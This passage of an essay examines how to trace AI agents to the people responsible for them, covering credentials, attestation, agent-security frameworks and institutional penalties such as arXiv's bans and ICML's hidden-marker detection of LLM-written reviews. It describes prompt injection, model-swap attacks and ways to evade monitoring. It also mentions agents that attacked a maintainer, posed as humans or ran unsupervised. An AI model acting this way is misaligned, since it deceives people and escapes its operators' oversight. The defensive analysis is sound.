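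Suppose Paula Brandt is a real programmer who wants her agent to fix bugs in the charting library. She registers the agent's public key with GitHub and signs a credential that lets it open pull requests and answer comments in that one project for 30 days. Two days later the agent finds a bug, writes twelve lines and submits them. GitHub checks the chain, and the maintainer sees something like this beside the code:

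| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Submitted by | An agent registered to Paula Brandt |
| Acting for | Paula Brandt (account with a confirmed email address) |
| Permitted actions | Open pull requests and reply to comments in this project |
| Valid until | 4 January 2027 |
| Revoked | No |

The panel is invented, but current designs could support it. The maintainer now knows that software sent the patch, which account authorised it and whom to ask about the patch. If the agent misbehaves, Paula can revoke its credential without changing her own password, and GitHub can block every agent registered to her.

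The maintainer still doesn't know whether Paula has read the patch. Paula signed the credential two days before the patch existed, so her signature can't be evidence that she read it. The maintainer also doesn't know whether Paula Brandt is a real name, because GitHub checked only an email address.

### From agent IDs to delegation

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The ID would work like an aircraft's tail number, which leads an investigator to that plane's maintenance history. If an agent began to spam discussion forums, the forums could report its ID to the company running it, which could find the session and shut it down. An agent that started other agents would pass on a link to its own ID, so the police could trace a scam call back through several agents to the user who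 started the first one.

These IDs mainly identify the agent and the company that runs it. Chan and colleagues thought including the user's identity might be appropriate only when the stakes were high, because of the risk to privacy. The company would usually know who its customer was. But an agent on a private computer, such as MJ Rathbun, has no such company. Chan and colleagues left this case for later work and suggested a free automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that secure many websites.

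*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which a recipient can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has permitted the action. The agent presents three tokens, which are small signed files. An ID token from a login provider such as Google identifies the user, and an agent-ID token describes the agent. The user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, so nobody can reuse it for a different agent.

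This builds on login systems that millions of websites already run, but it lets the login provider see which services a person's agent visits. South and colleagues discuss an alternative called verifiable credentials, which are signed statements in a standard World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) format. The holder can keep them and show only the parts a recipient needs, without always going through one central provider. Login systems have better-tested software for tasks such as revocation, so the framework's designers expect people to combine the two.

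Paula could try to limit her agent's scope by telling it in plain English to fix only small, useful bugs, but ordinary software can't reliably enforce that instruction. It can enforce a rule that the agent may write to only one repository. South and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what an agent can access. An AI model would translate the user's instructions into strict rules, which the user would then approve. Such rules can help a maintainer by keeping an agent out of a project altogether, but they can't make the agent submit only patches worth reviewing.

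Later proposals added more information about the agent. Nagabhushanaradhya's *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) specifies standard ways to describe an agent, its chain of delegation and the evidence about its software. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) combine a time-limited delegation from a human with fingerprints of the agent's model and behaviour. They worry that somebody could build a good reputation for one agent and then secretly run a different model under the same identity. The same problem arises when a person rents out their account to someone else.

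### Agent Authenticator

Coding agents mostly use whatever passwords and access keys they find on a developer's computer. Anyone who copies such a key can use it from anywhere. An agent can also give one away if it reads a web page or bug report containing hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source programs that connect agents to tools, which found that 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

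Ganesan, an independent researcher, models his alternative on passkeys, which replace a password with a separate key pair for each website. The private key usually stays on the user's device, and the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. An agent can't do this, so in Ganesan's design a separate program called the authenticator keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs at the agent's request without giving it the keys. The software that launches the agent supplies the website's address, so an attacker who tricks the agent into visiting a fake GitHub gets no usable login.

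Paula would use her own passkey to sign a mandate, Ganesan's version of a delegation credential. It lists the services and actions she permits, the expiry date, and the actions that need her fresh approval each time. Suppose she puts opening a pull request on that last list:

1. The agent finishes its twelve lines and asks the authenticator to submit them.
2. The authenticator checks the mandate and sends a summary of the action to Paula's phone.
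3. Paula approves with her fingerprint. Her approval covers this one action, and nobody can reuse it for another.
4. The authenticator signs the request and marks it as approved by a human. Replies to comments would get a different mark, which means only that they fall within the mandate.
5. GitHub checks that the agent's key is still valid, that the signature answers a fresh challenge from GitHub, and that the mandate permits the action. It also checks a counter that must rise with every signature, because a counter that stalls suggests that somebody has copied the key. Finally, it checks Paula's approval.

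The maintainer could now see that Paula approved this pull request at a particular time. The description she signs has to include a hash of the code for her approval to cover the twelve lines themselves, and not only the act of sending something. At Bashi AI, where agents approved changes through Manji's login, requiring approval on a separate phone would have shown which changes a person had approved.

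An agent may pass part of its job to another agent only if the mandate allows it, and the second agent can't receive wider permissions than the first. Every agent in the chain needs its own verified key. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal proof that one agent nobody can verify undermines the checks on every agent after it.

The authenticator also keeps a signed record of each action it allows or refuses. Each entry depends on the one before, and the services the agent contacts receive a fingerprint of the latest entry, so it would be hard to rewrite the record unnoticed. Investigators could rely on this record more than on session transcripts on a contributor's computer. It would show what the agent did at outside services, but not what Paula read before she approved it.

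Ganesan checks the design against five security incidents from 2025 and 2026 and expects it would have blocked three and contained two. One he expects it to have blocked was a worm that stole developers' keys and used them to publish infected software packages. With Agent Authenticator, each publication would have needed a person's approval. The comparison is plausible, but it rests on his reading of the incident reports. He hasn't built a full version, so there are no measurements of how fast it runs or whether people would use it properly.

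### What attestation can show

Attestation is signed evidence about how something was done, such as which device held a key or which software ran. A security chip can sign a statement that it created a key and won't release it. Some systems can also hash the software as it loads and sign the result. The recipient compares the hash with the expected value, but has to trust the manufacturer that the chip works as claimed.

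Manufacturers use different formats, so Agent Authenticator would convert their evidence into four levels.

| Level | Where the agent's key is | What else the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In ordinary software | Nothing |
| 1 | In the operating system's key store, or replaced by a cloud service's own identity for the program | No hardware isolation |
| 2 | In dedicated secure hardware | The rest of the computer isn't isolated |
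| 3 | In a protected environment | The agent's code is isolated there too, and the software that runs it has been measured |

A typical laptop could reach level 2, which is strong evidence that a thief can't copy the key to another machine. Level 2 is weaker evidence about who used the key on the laptop itself, because most desktop operating systems can't attest which program asked for a signature. Ganesan's authenticator tries to identify that program in software, but someone with administrator rights can defeat it, and an agent's operator normally has those rights on their own computer.

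No level shows that a person was paying attention. A chip can measure a program because the program is a file, and the same file always gives the same hash, but Paula's understanding of twelve lines of code can't be hashed. Her passkey can prove that somebody touched the device and unlocked it, which she could do without reading the code.

Frequent requests for approval make this worse. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users grant permissions without reviewing them. Ganesan tries to limit this fatigue by requesting approval only for the actions listed in the mandate, but acknowledges that a study would be needed to find out whether people read the requests.

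Approval logs can still expose careless supervision. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that a firm's claim about how closely people supervise an agent should fail if its logs show "reflexive acceptance". Forty approvals in a minute would be good evidence that nobody was reading, but a slower pace, such as forty in a day, would be only weak evidence of actual reading.

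### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Agent Authenticator starts from one person and her agent, whereas Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, consider organisations whose agents deal with each other, such as two universities exchanging student records. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and exchanges public keys with its partners, so they don't need a central authority. ATI divides its checks into five groups, which it calls "planes".

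| Plane | What it does |
|---|---|
| Identity | Checks that the agent signed the request with its own key |
| Trust | Checks that a recognised organisation certified the key, and that the certificate is still valid |
| Attestation | Checks that the agent is running its approved model, tools and basic instructions |
| Policy | Checks each attempt to read or change data against fixed rules |
| Accountability | Keeps a signed log of the actions that were allowed |

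Nguyen and Husain tested this in a simulation with 14 kinds of attack. They ran each attack on five AI models, in five wordings, three times. Without any defence, 43% of the attacks failed because the models sometimes refused. With the four blocking planes switched on, 84% failed. For three of the attacks, Nguyen and Husain inferred some values from how the checks work instead of measuring them. For the other 11, which they measured throughout, the share that failed rose from 40% to 80%.

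The planes worked well against the problems they were built for. Attacks that secretly replaced the agent's model always succeeded without attestation and never with it. With the policy rules in place, 71% of attempts to make another organisation change its records failed, up from 16% without them. Prompt injection failed about half the time with or without the planes, because an approved agent with a valid certificate can still obey a malicious instruction in the data it reads.

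The 84% is an average over attacks that the researchers chose, so it doesn't predict what share of real attacks ATI would stop. Adding three attacks that the planes block completely raises the average from 80% to 84%. The agents also ran on small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and the simulation ran in one process on one machine. The results for certificates and model checks should depend less on these conditions, because ordinary code rejects the request before the agent's model sees it.

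ATI handles volume easily. Its checks took about 174 microseconds per request, and agents completed ordinary tasks about as often with them as without.

A bigger limitation for someone receiving work from strangers is that ATI's certificates name an organisation and a role, but no person. A university that receives a bad request can telephone its partner, but most open-source contributors have no organisation to certify their agents. The simulation also left out signed delegation, because a single monitor could trace where every request came from. So it provides evidence that checking agents' certificates and software works, but it doesn't test delegation credentials.

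ATI's attestation also depends on the host, the computer that runs the agent, to report accurately which model and instructions the agent is using. A compromised host can send a false report. Partners with a contract can reasonably accept this risk, but the attestation is a poor basis for trusting an unknown operator, who controls the host.

### AgentDID

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to identify agents without a central login provider. The agent's controller registers an identifier and public keys on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company runs. Issuers then give the agent verifiable credentials about its model, tools and tested abilities. When two agents meet, one asks the other to sign a random challenge, complete a small task that requires particular tools, and return a hash of their conversation so far. It uses the answers to check whether the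 other agent is working properly now, which an old credential can't show.

On a test blockchain, a full check took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents ran it or 50 pairs did at once. Most of that time was spent waiting for the blockchain and the AI model. A project could easily wait that long for a pull request, but a website couldn't reasonably do so for every visit.

The system is less useful for finding the operator. Its security proof assumes that controllers and issuers do their part correctly, and a maintainer dealing with a stranger can't assume that. Xu and colleagues also estimate that registering an identifier costs 88 cents, so one party could have a hundred for less than $90. Whether they represent a hundred trustworthy agents depends on how carefully the issuers check.

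### What exists today

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards, drafts, regulations and guidelines in April 2026 and rated only one entry as ready for use. That entry covers WIMSE and SPIFFE, two related efforts that give running programs short-lived certificates. The certificates show which program is making a request, but not what it may do or for whom. OAuth works for one step of delegation, from a person to an app. No deployed standard could verify a longer chain, in which a person's agent hands work to another agent. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, was meant to combine the existing pieces, but its security sections were unfinished. Ganesan still listed it as work in progress in November.

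The US government is at an early stage too. NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and plans to support open-source protocols and research into agent security and identity. It also set a 2 April deadline for comments on a separate paper about agent identity. According to the law firm Pillsbury, that project may lead to a demonstration of how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. Otsuka and colleagues note that NIST's paper gave no guidance on how to build anything.

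OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs the requests it sends to websites, and the internet company Cloudflare offers sites a way to check such signatures. A site can then tell a real ChatGPT agent from a program that merely uses its name. However, the signature does not identify the customer who gave the instruction.

Experts and companies broadly agree on the aim. An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing agents, one of which is traceable identity. Under this principle, each agent should have a unique identifier, so that others can verify which agent they are dealing with, trace its actions afterwards and intervene if it malfunctions. Its credentials should have a limited scope and lifetime, and it shouldn't be able to pass them on. The principle leaves organisations to decide what happens when an agent keeps running after the session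 in which somebody authorised it. They need an answer for cases like MJ Rathbun, which its operator left running for days after the attack on Shambaugh.

| System | State in late 2026 | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | In wide use | An account holder gave an app limited access |
| Signed web requests | In use by some agents | Which company's agent sent a request |
| Verifiable credentials | Published standard | An issuer signed a statement about the holder |
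| IETF agent identity draft | Unfinished | Nothing yet |
| NIST's agent identity project | Early work | Nothing yet |
| ATI | Simulated, with software released | Which organisation certified an agent, and what its host reports about it |
| AgentDID | Prototype on a test network | Control of an identifier, and whether the agent is working now |
| Agent Authenticator | Design only | If built, which account holder authorised an agent or approved an action |

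Large companies can also buy products that register agents and assign human owners to them. Ganesan knows of none that ties an agent's key both to attested hardware and to a mandate signed with a person's passkey.

### Agents that show no credential

An agent that uses its operator's login has no agent credential to show. GitHub receives the same password or key the operator would use, and the maintainer sees a person's name. An agent that opens its own account under an invented name looks the same, as the AI Security Institute's test agent did on myNetwork. Most human contributors would have no agent credential either, so a maintainer can't infer anything from its absence.

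Many agents use a person's login simply because that is the easiest way to set them up. If coding tools created a separate key and credential for the agent by default, the number of unlabelled agents would probably fall sharply, but operators who want their agent to pass as a person would keep using a person's login.

A platform could close this gap only by asking everyone for proof. Agents would show a delegation credential, and people would show a personhood credential or use a passkey for each submission. South and colleagues suggest combining delegation with checks on people in this way. These checks would put a new burden on every human contributor, and a person could still use her passkey to submit work an agent had written.

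In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed a milder approach, in which services could test whether a visitor behaves like a person and ask those who fail for an agent ID. Agents without an ID could still get in but would face restrictions, such as a limit on how often they could use the service. The test now seems unreliable for finding hidden agents, since Westwood's survey agent could imitate a person's behaviour.

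Agent Authenticator isn't designed to solve this problem. Its list of threats covers attackers who trick the agent, malicious programs on the same computer, fake websites and tampered cloud software, but explicitly excludes a person who knowingly approves something harmful. The design would protect Paula from people who want to misuse her agent, but the charting library would have much less protection if Paula herself knowingly approved a harmful submission.

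### The check on the operator

The chain of signatures ends at the operator's key, and the credential is only as reliable as the evidence connecting that key to a person. Ganesan wants a named human to approve every credential, but his design links the agent to whatever account that human has with the service. If the service asked only for an email address, someone could sign a mandate under the invented name Paula Brandt, and every signature in the chain would still be valid.

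The kind of check also determines what a project can do later. Proof of personhood lets a project ban an operator and all her agents. A passport check allows the same ban and puts her legal name on file.

Neither check prevents someone from lending an ID. Chan and colleagues think people may hesitate to do so because the borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. As with rented personhood credentials, that risk won't deter someone who has no reputation to lose.

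Credentials can also be stolen, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns. Secure hardware makes theft much harder, but it may also make a false accusation more convincing. Chan and colleagues worry about innocent users who can't explain how an ID system failed, and argue that an ID shouldn't be the only evidence against anyone. An investigator should therefore treat a valid signature as a good reason to contact Paula, but still listen if she says her computer was compromised.

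### Why would anyone ask for a credential?

Payment companies have moved faster than publishers and software projects. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that ties a user's signed mandate to the contents of a transaction, and a Visa protocol that lets shops authenticate agents. The parties to a payment can lose money immediately if nobody authorised it. They can also state precisely what the user agreed to, such as a price and a shop.

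A maintainer has less to gain from requiring a credential. She has to review an agent's patch either way, and she may lose good contributors who haven't set one up. A single small project also has little power to make operators change their tools. Chan and colleagues point to website security certificates, which became normal without central enforcement. Browsers warned users about sites that lacked them, and search engines and other organisations pushed for them.

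GitHub could play a similar role for open-source projects. It already counts an agent's pull requests towards the user's limit in each project. With delegation credentials, it could set one site-wide limit for all the agents acting for an account, which would have affected Kai Gritun much more than a per-project limit. *Provable Authority* proposes a method for payments that GitHub could adapt. Before each action, the system reserves part of the user's total allowance, so several agents working at once can't exceed it.

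A stricter limit for labelled agents would give operators a reason to leave the label off. GitHub would have to make the credential worth having, perhaps by allowing more submissions with it than without it. Projects could promise faster reviews to agents that carry the credential, although reviewers would then have less time for people who write their own code.

Freelance platforms are better placed to require credentials. They handle payments and already verify some members, and a client who hires an agent has good reason to want to know who will answer for the work. A platform could refuse to pay for work by an agent without a verified operator. It would still have to detect agents working through a verified person's ordinary account.

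## Once the responsible person is known, can they be held to account?

A maintainer can use a signed credential to trace a patch to Paula Brandt, the person responsible for it. But STM's "route to consequences" matters only if an institution is able and willing to impose consequences on her. There are roughly five kinds of consequence, and each requires something different.

| Consequence | What the institution needs | Who can escape it |
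|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | A way to recognise the person if they come back | Someone who can get another account |
| Loss of standing | A name that other people know | Someone with no reputation under that name |
| Loss of money | A deposit, or a payment it hasn't made yet | Someone who has already been paid |
| Civil liability | A legal person whom a court can reach | Someone abroad or without assets |
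| Prosecution | The same, and usually proof of intent or recklessness | Someone abroad, or who didn't know what the agent was doing |

A maintainer can ban an account in seconds without learning anyone's name. Suing someone requires their legal name, a lawyer and a lot of time, and a bad patch rarely harms a volunteer enough to justify it. Institutions that receive careless AI-generated work therefore mostly respond by excluding people or rejecting their work.

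### arXiv's one-year ban

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich (2026), who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model wrote. His examples were references to papers that don't exist and remarks the model addressed to its user, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note that the numbers in a table are placeholders. arXiv allows authors to use AI, and its code of conduct already made each author responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it.

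Evidence of this kind helps show whether the author was involved in the work, which hardly any other check can test. A leftover request for the real measurements is strong evidence that nobody read that page, though the absence of such mistakes doesn't show that the author read the paper. An invented reference is somewhat weaker evidence, because an author could work carefully through the argument without looking up every entry in the bibliography.

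The procedure has several steps, which Ha (2026) and CERN Courier (2026) describe between them:

1. A detection algorithm picks out suspect papers, or a reader complains about one that arXiv has already posted.
2. A moderator, who is a volunteer expert in the field, flags the evidence.
3. The chair of the relevant section confirms it.
4. arXiv bans the authors for a year. One offence is enough.
5. The authors can appeal.

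Dietterich's announcement said that after the year, arXiv would take an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted them. A blogger at Economist Writing Every Day pointed out that this amounted to a lifetime ban on using arXiv for preprints, which come before peer review. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder policy to CERN Courier. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and in a number of cases, depending on the offence, arXiv will ask for peer-reviewed work first. After three such papers, there is typically no further restriction.

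The ban covers every listed author who agreed to be listed. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked Dietterich how arXiv would know who had agreed, since anyone could put Kontorovich's name on a bad paper and upload it. Sigurðsson answers that adding someone without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the researchers' institutions. That deals with the culprit once somebody has established the facts, but it doesn't prevent people from being listed without their consent. Another researcher suggested requiring co-authors to confirm their names, which would be a sensible addition.

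arXiv also makes an exception for physics collaborations with thousands of members. It would leave the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted the paper, though it might suspend that person too. Sigurðsson said that outsiders had sometimes listed an entire collaboration as authors without telling it.

### Can arXiv enforce it?

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv could enforce its ban on authors who submit AI content. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he argued that staff would have to judge every case and answer every appeal, which would be onerous even if they pursued only a small fraction of offenders. Enforcing the ban selectively would save work but give authors little reason to fear it.

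The available figures support him. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for references with no matching publication in 2.5 million papers from arXiv and three other collections. Odd formatting and gaps in the databases left some references unmatched even before language models existed, so the researchers counted only the increase over that earlier level. They estimated that 78.8% of invented citations submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists.

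Most of the affected papers contained only a few references with no match. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points between 2020 and August 2025. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. If 3.6% of those had the same problem, there would be about 1,450 cases that month. arXiv has nearly 300 volunteer moderators, who already handle around 1,000 papers a day, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), summarising a report in *Nature*. The site also reports that arXiv banned a batch of authors in May over invented references, but does not give the number.

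Selective enforcement could also be unfair. When someone on X predicted that arXiv would spare well-connected researchers, Dietterich accepted that both the detection algorithm and the moderators could be biased, and invited researchers to study the question.

The Next Web observes that the rule also catches only careless authors. It misses anyone who submits fluent nonsense or made-up data with a tidy bibliography. An author can also use software to check the references, which removes the fake ones, and the evidence with them, without anyone having read the paper. But because the rule is narrow, arXiv doesn't have to decide how much AI use is too much or ban anyone based on an AI detector's uncertain result.

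arXiv's defence is that it wants to reduce its workload more than to catch everyone. Sigurðsson wrote that the extra penalty was largely meant to stop "n00bs and bad actors" from submitting terrible papers over and over. For this purpose, arXiv doesn't need to find every fake reference, as long as it finds the people who keep coming back. Dietterich told Gault (2026) in October that a relatively small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Banning those authors would help even if thousands of papers with one bad reference got through. But arXiv was then introducing a limit of two new papers per author each month, so the bans had evidently not solved its problem with volume.

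Anna Abalkina, a research integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the policy as a measure against paper mills. But a ban applies to the listed authors, who are often a mill's customers. The mill itself loses only the customers whom bans deter.

### ICML's 497 rejected papers

ICML, the machine-learning conference, had an easier task in March 2026 because the people it wanted to punish had submitted papers they cared about. ICML asks each paper's authors to nominate a "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other people's submissions in return. That year it had two policies on using language models in reviewing. Policy A banned them except for incidental uses such as spell-checking, and Policy B let reviewers use them to help understand papers and polish their reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

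In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report that 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A used a language model anyway, in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. ICML rejected the 497 papers on whose behalf they were reviewing, about 2% of submissions. It also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool for using a model in more than half of their reviews.

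ICML detected this by putting a marker, invisible to human readers, in each paper it sent out. A language model that processed the file would tend to include two particular phrases in its review. ICML chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every case. This is much better evidence than an ordinary AI detector provides, because it doesn't depend on what AI-written text usually looks like.

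The method misses a lot, however. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could avoid detection by rewriting the text or finding the marker, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues accept that they may have caught only some of the most careless cases, so the true number of broken promises was probably higher.

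The penalty also affected co-authors who had written no review and broken no rule. A doctoral student could have lost a year's main paper because a senior colleague pasted someone else's manuscript into a chatbot. In ICML's defence, Agarwal and colleagues had announced beforehand that it might reject all the papers of reviewers who failed in their duties, and the authors had nominated the reviewer themselves. Sharing the penalty gives co-authors a reason to nominate someone conscientious. But they have little control over that person afterwards, and a student may have had no real say in the nomination. So it is debatable whether the penalty was fair, even though the evidence was very good.

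One critic quoted in Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* predicted that the penalty would "only demotivate all the reviewers", who would avoid any option that bans AI. If so, fewer ICML reviewers would break a promise not to use AI, but more reviews would be AI-assisted. Deleting reviews also hurt uninvolved authors, because some papers then needed new reviewers.

ICML could impose these penalties without passports or a court because it had the power to reject the papers. The other 108 reviewers had broken the same promise but faced lighter consequences, because they weren't reciprocal reviewers for an active submission and so had no paper at stake.

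### Who has to honour an agent's contract?

Outside a conference's own rules, an injured party has to rely on the law, and no legal system treats an agent as a person, so nobody can sue an agent or send it to prison. On the website RentAHuman, agents post tasks, such as checking whether a shop exists at its stated address, and pay people to do them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who joined the site, cites the platform's figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups. If an agent doesn't pay, the worker might have a claim against the agent's developer, the account holder or RentAHuman itself, but the commentary finds no clear answer as to which.

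Existing law provides some basis for holding the responsible person to account. Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, recognises contracts that software makes without human review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says a court would probably treat the agent as the deployer's instrument and hold the deployer to the contract. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in a 2024 case about misleading advice. A chatbot on Air Canada's website had told a customer that he could claim a discount the airline didn't offer. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is persuasive.

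The chatbot also clearly belonged to Air Canada, whereas a worker on RentAHuman may not know whose agent hired her. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call this the disclosure problem. Agency law, which covers people who act for others, encourages agents to reveal the principal, the person they act for, so that third parties know whom they are dealing with and who is liable. Riedl and Desai want AI agents for online commerce to do the same. Payments on RentAHuman go through ordinary cards and bank transfers, so somebody's bank account is probably behind each task, but the worker would need the platform's help or a court order to find out whose.

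Agency law also relies on penalties that don't work on software. If someone tells a human assistant to spend up to $100 on a delivery and the assistant spends $150, the assistant may have to pay the extra $50. An AI agent has no money of its own and doesn't fear lawsuits. Any penalty has to fall on a person or company, so it can discourage mistakes only by making that person or company more careful.

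### Who is liable for harm the operator didn't foresee?

Contracts are the easier case because the operator usually wanted the agent to make some kind of deal. When an agent harms a stranger, civil liability often depends on whether the defendant should have foreseen the harm, and criminal liability generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. JURIST argues that AI agents create a new gap here, because an agent given a broad goal can issue an unlawful instruction that its operator never wrote, reviewed or expected.

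MJ Rathbun's operator, who denied ordering or reading the attack on Shambaugh, could make this argument, though it was probably stronger in February 2026 than it would be now. Foreseeability depends on what people know, and Shambaugh's case received wide attention. The next person who leaves an agent unsupervised with a blog and instructions never to back down will find it harder to say that nobody could have expected trouble. Each well-publicised incident adds to what people know, but past incidents won't help with a kind of harm that no agent has caused before.

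*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also warns that an operator might escape liability by failing to control an agent at all, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. An operator who reads every submission would then be easier to sue than one who reads none. A court could still find the second operator negligent for letting the agent run unsupervised, but the legal scholar Noam Kolt, whom the paper cites, questions whether the usual test of foreseeable harm suits such unpredictable agents.

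Strict liability would avoid the problem by making someone pay regardless of fault. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of legal proposals, describes how Lior would apply strict liability to the people and companies behind an agent, with developers and deployers sometimes liable together. Operators would have a good reason to supervise their agents or insure against mistakes. The cost could be heavy for hobbyists, and a developer might have to pay for a customer's recklessness. The survey also covers proposals to build agents that refuse illegal orders and to give agents limited legal personality. An agent with legal personality could be sued, but any damages would go unpaid unless it also had to hold money or insurance.

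Legislators haven't settled this question. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) still describes it as a challenge to hold a company's human founder liable for what autonomous agents do.

All of these rules need a defendant. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes "orphan" agents, whose deployer has died, dissolved, hidden or never existed as a legal person. It proposes letting only registered agents with a responsible legal person do business. This might work for paid transactions, because banks and payment companies could refuse unregistered agents. It would do little for a software project, where agents can submit patches through human accounts.

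### California's bot law

A 2018 California law has required some bots to identify themselves since July 2019. According to Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), it forbids using a bot to communicate with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote.

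Few of the open-source cases would meet all of those conditions, since a free patch involves neither a purchase nor a vote. An agent that sold articles to a California magazine under an invented name would come much closer, but the editor would still have to show what the agent's operator intended. The law also defines a bot as an account where a person is responsible for none, or almost none, of the activity, so an account that a programmer shares with his agents, as Manji did, might not count.

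The law gives injured people no right to sue under it, though they may try California's unfair competition law, according to Mondaq's reprint of the article. No enforcement case seems to have become widely known in the seven years since the law took effect. This seems more likely to be because violations are hard to prove and few officials have looked for them than because people comply. A 2025 bill, AB 410, proposed to let the state's Attorney General and local prosecutors bring civil cases. According to the text on LegiPlex, it would also have widened the definition to cover accounts that mostly post generative AI output and that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. Those changes wouldn't help prosecutors find an operator, but they would make the law easier to enforce once prosecutors had found one.

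### People who have little to fear

Many operators are hard to hold to account even after they are identified, because they are in another country. American prosecutors could jail Didenko, but the North Korean workers who used the stolen identities he supplied were mostly out of reach. Small claims are usually not worth pursuing abroad, so a magazine that paid a few hundred dollars for a fabricated article won't hire a foreign lawyer to get the money back. Exclusion works better across borders, since arXiv can ban an author as easily in one country as in another.

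But exclusion only hurts people who want to stay. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 32.1% of the last-named authors on arXiv papers with invented citations had no earlier publications. These authors have no record to lose, though they may still care about being able to post papers in future, and arXiv's endorsement rule makes it harder for them to return under a new name. Exclusion does not hurt someone who needed just one paper for a job application and already has it, or people who rent out accounts they never meant to use.

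An institution can give people something to lose by holding a deposit or delaying payment until it has checked the work. Freelance platforms can do this fairly easily. It would be awkward for a volunteer project to ask unpaid contributors for money, and a deposit large enough to matter to a company with a hundred agents would keep out most students.

An institution's own rules are often more useful than the law against operators who didn't foresee what their agents would do. arXiv doesn't have to prove that an author expected the model to invent a reference, because she accepted responsibility for the whole paper when she put her name on it. GitHub's terms likewise make account holders responsible for everything that happens under their accounts. Institutions can't use these rules to make anyone pay for serious damage, but they can act against a careless operator without determining what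 he knew.

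## Is it cheaper to check the work or the sender?

Identity checks cost money, take time, and shut out some honest people. An institution could avoid all this by ignoring the sender and judging only the work. If a patch fixes a bug, users benefit no matter who wrote it.

### The case for judging only the work

Open source has benefited from anonymous contributors. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto released the first Bitcoin software in 2009, and other programmers have maintained it since without knowing who that was. Contributors may also hide their names for more ordinary reasons, such as an employer who might object or harassment they have faced in the past.

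The argument is especially strong for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg founded and leads curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. People often advise him to ignore anything made with AI. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, replies that a real vulnerability endangers users however it was found. Casey Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, makes the same point about the sender: "If someone finds a vulnerability, they've found a vulnerability." Ellis founded Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for such reports, so his business depends on outsiders being able to send them. He accepts restrictions on people with little reputation to buy time, but not as a lasting solution.

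Rules about how work is made can also penalize honest contributors. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, De Icaza (2026) describes offering the Godot game engine a small bug fix that his team had already tested in production. He disclosed that he had used AI, and Godot rejected the fix under its rules. A less scrupulous contributor would not have disclosed the AI use. His team now keeps such fixes in its own copy of the code, where other Godot users don't benefit from them. De Icaza still cares about the person sending the work. He wants contributors to understand the problem, test the fix and discuss it themselves, but they could do all of that under a pseudonym.

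### A proof that a computer checks

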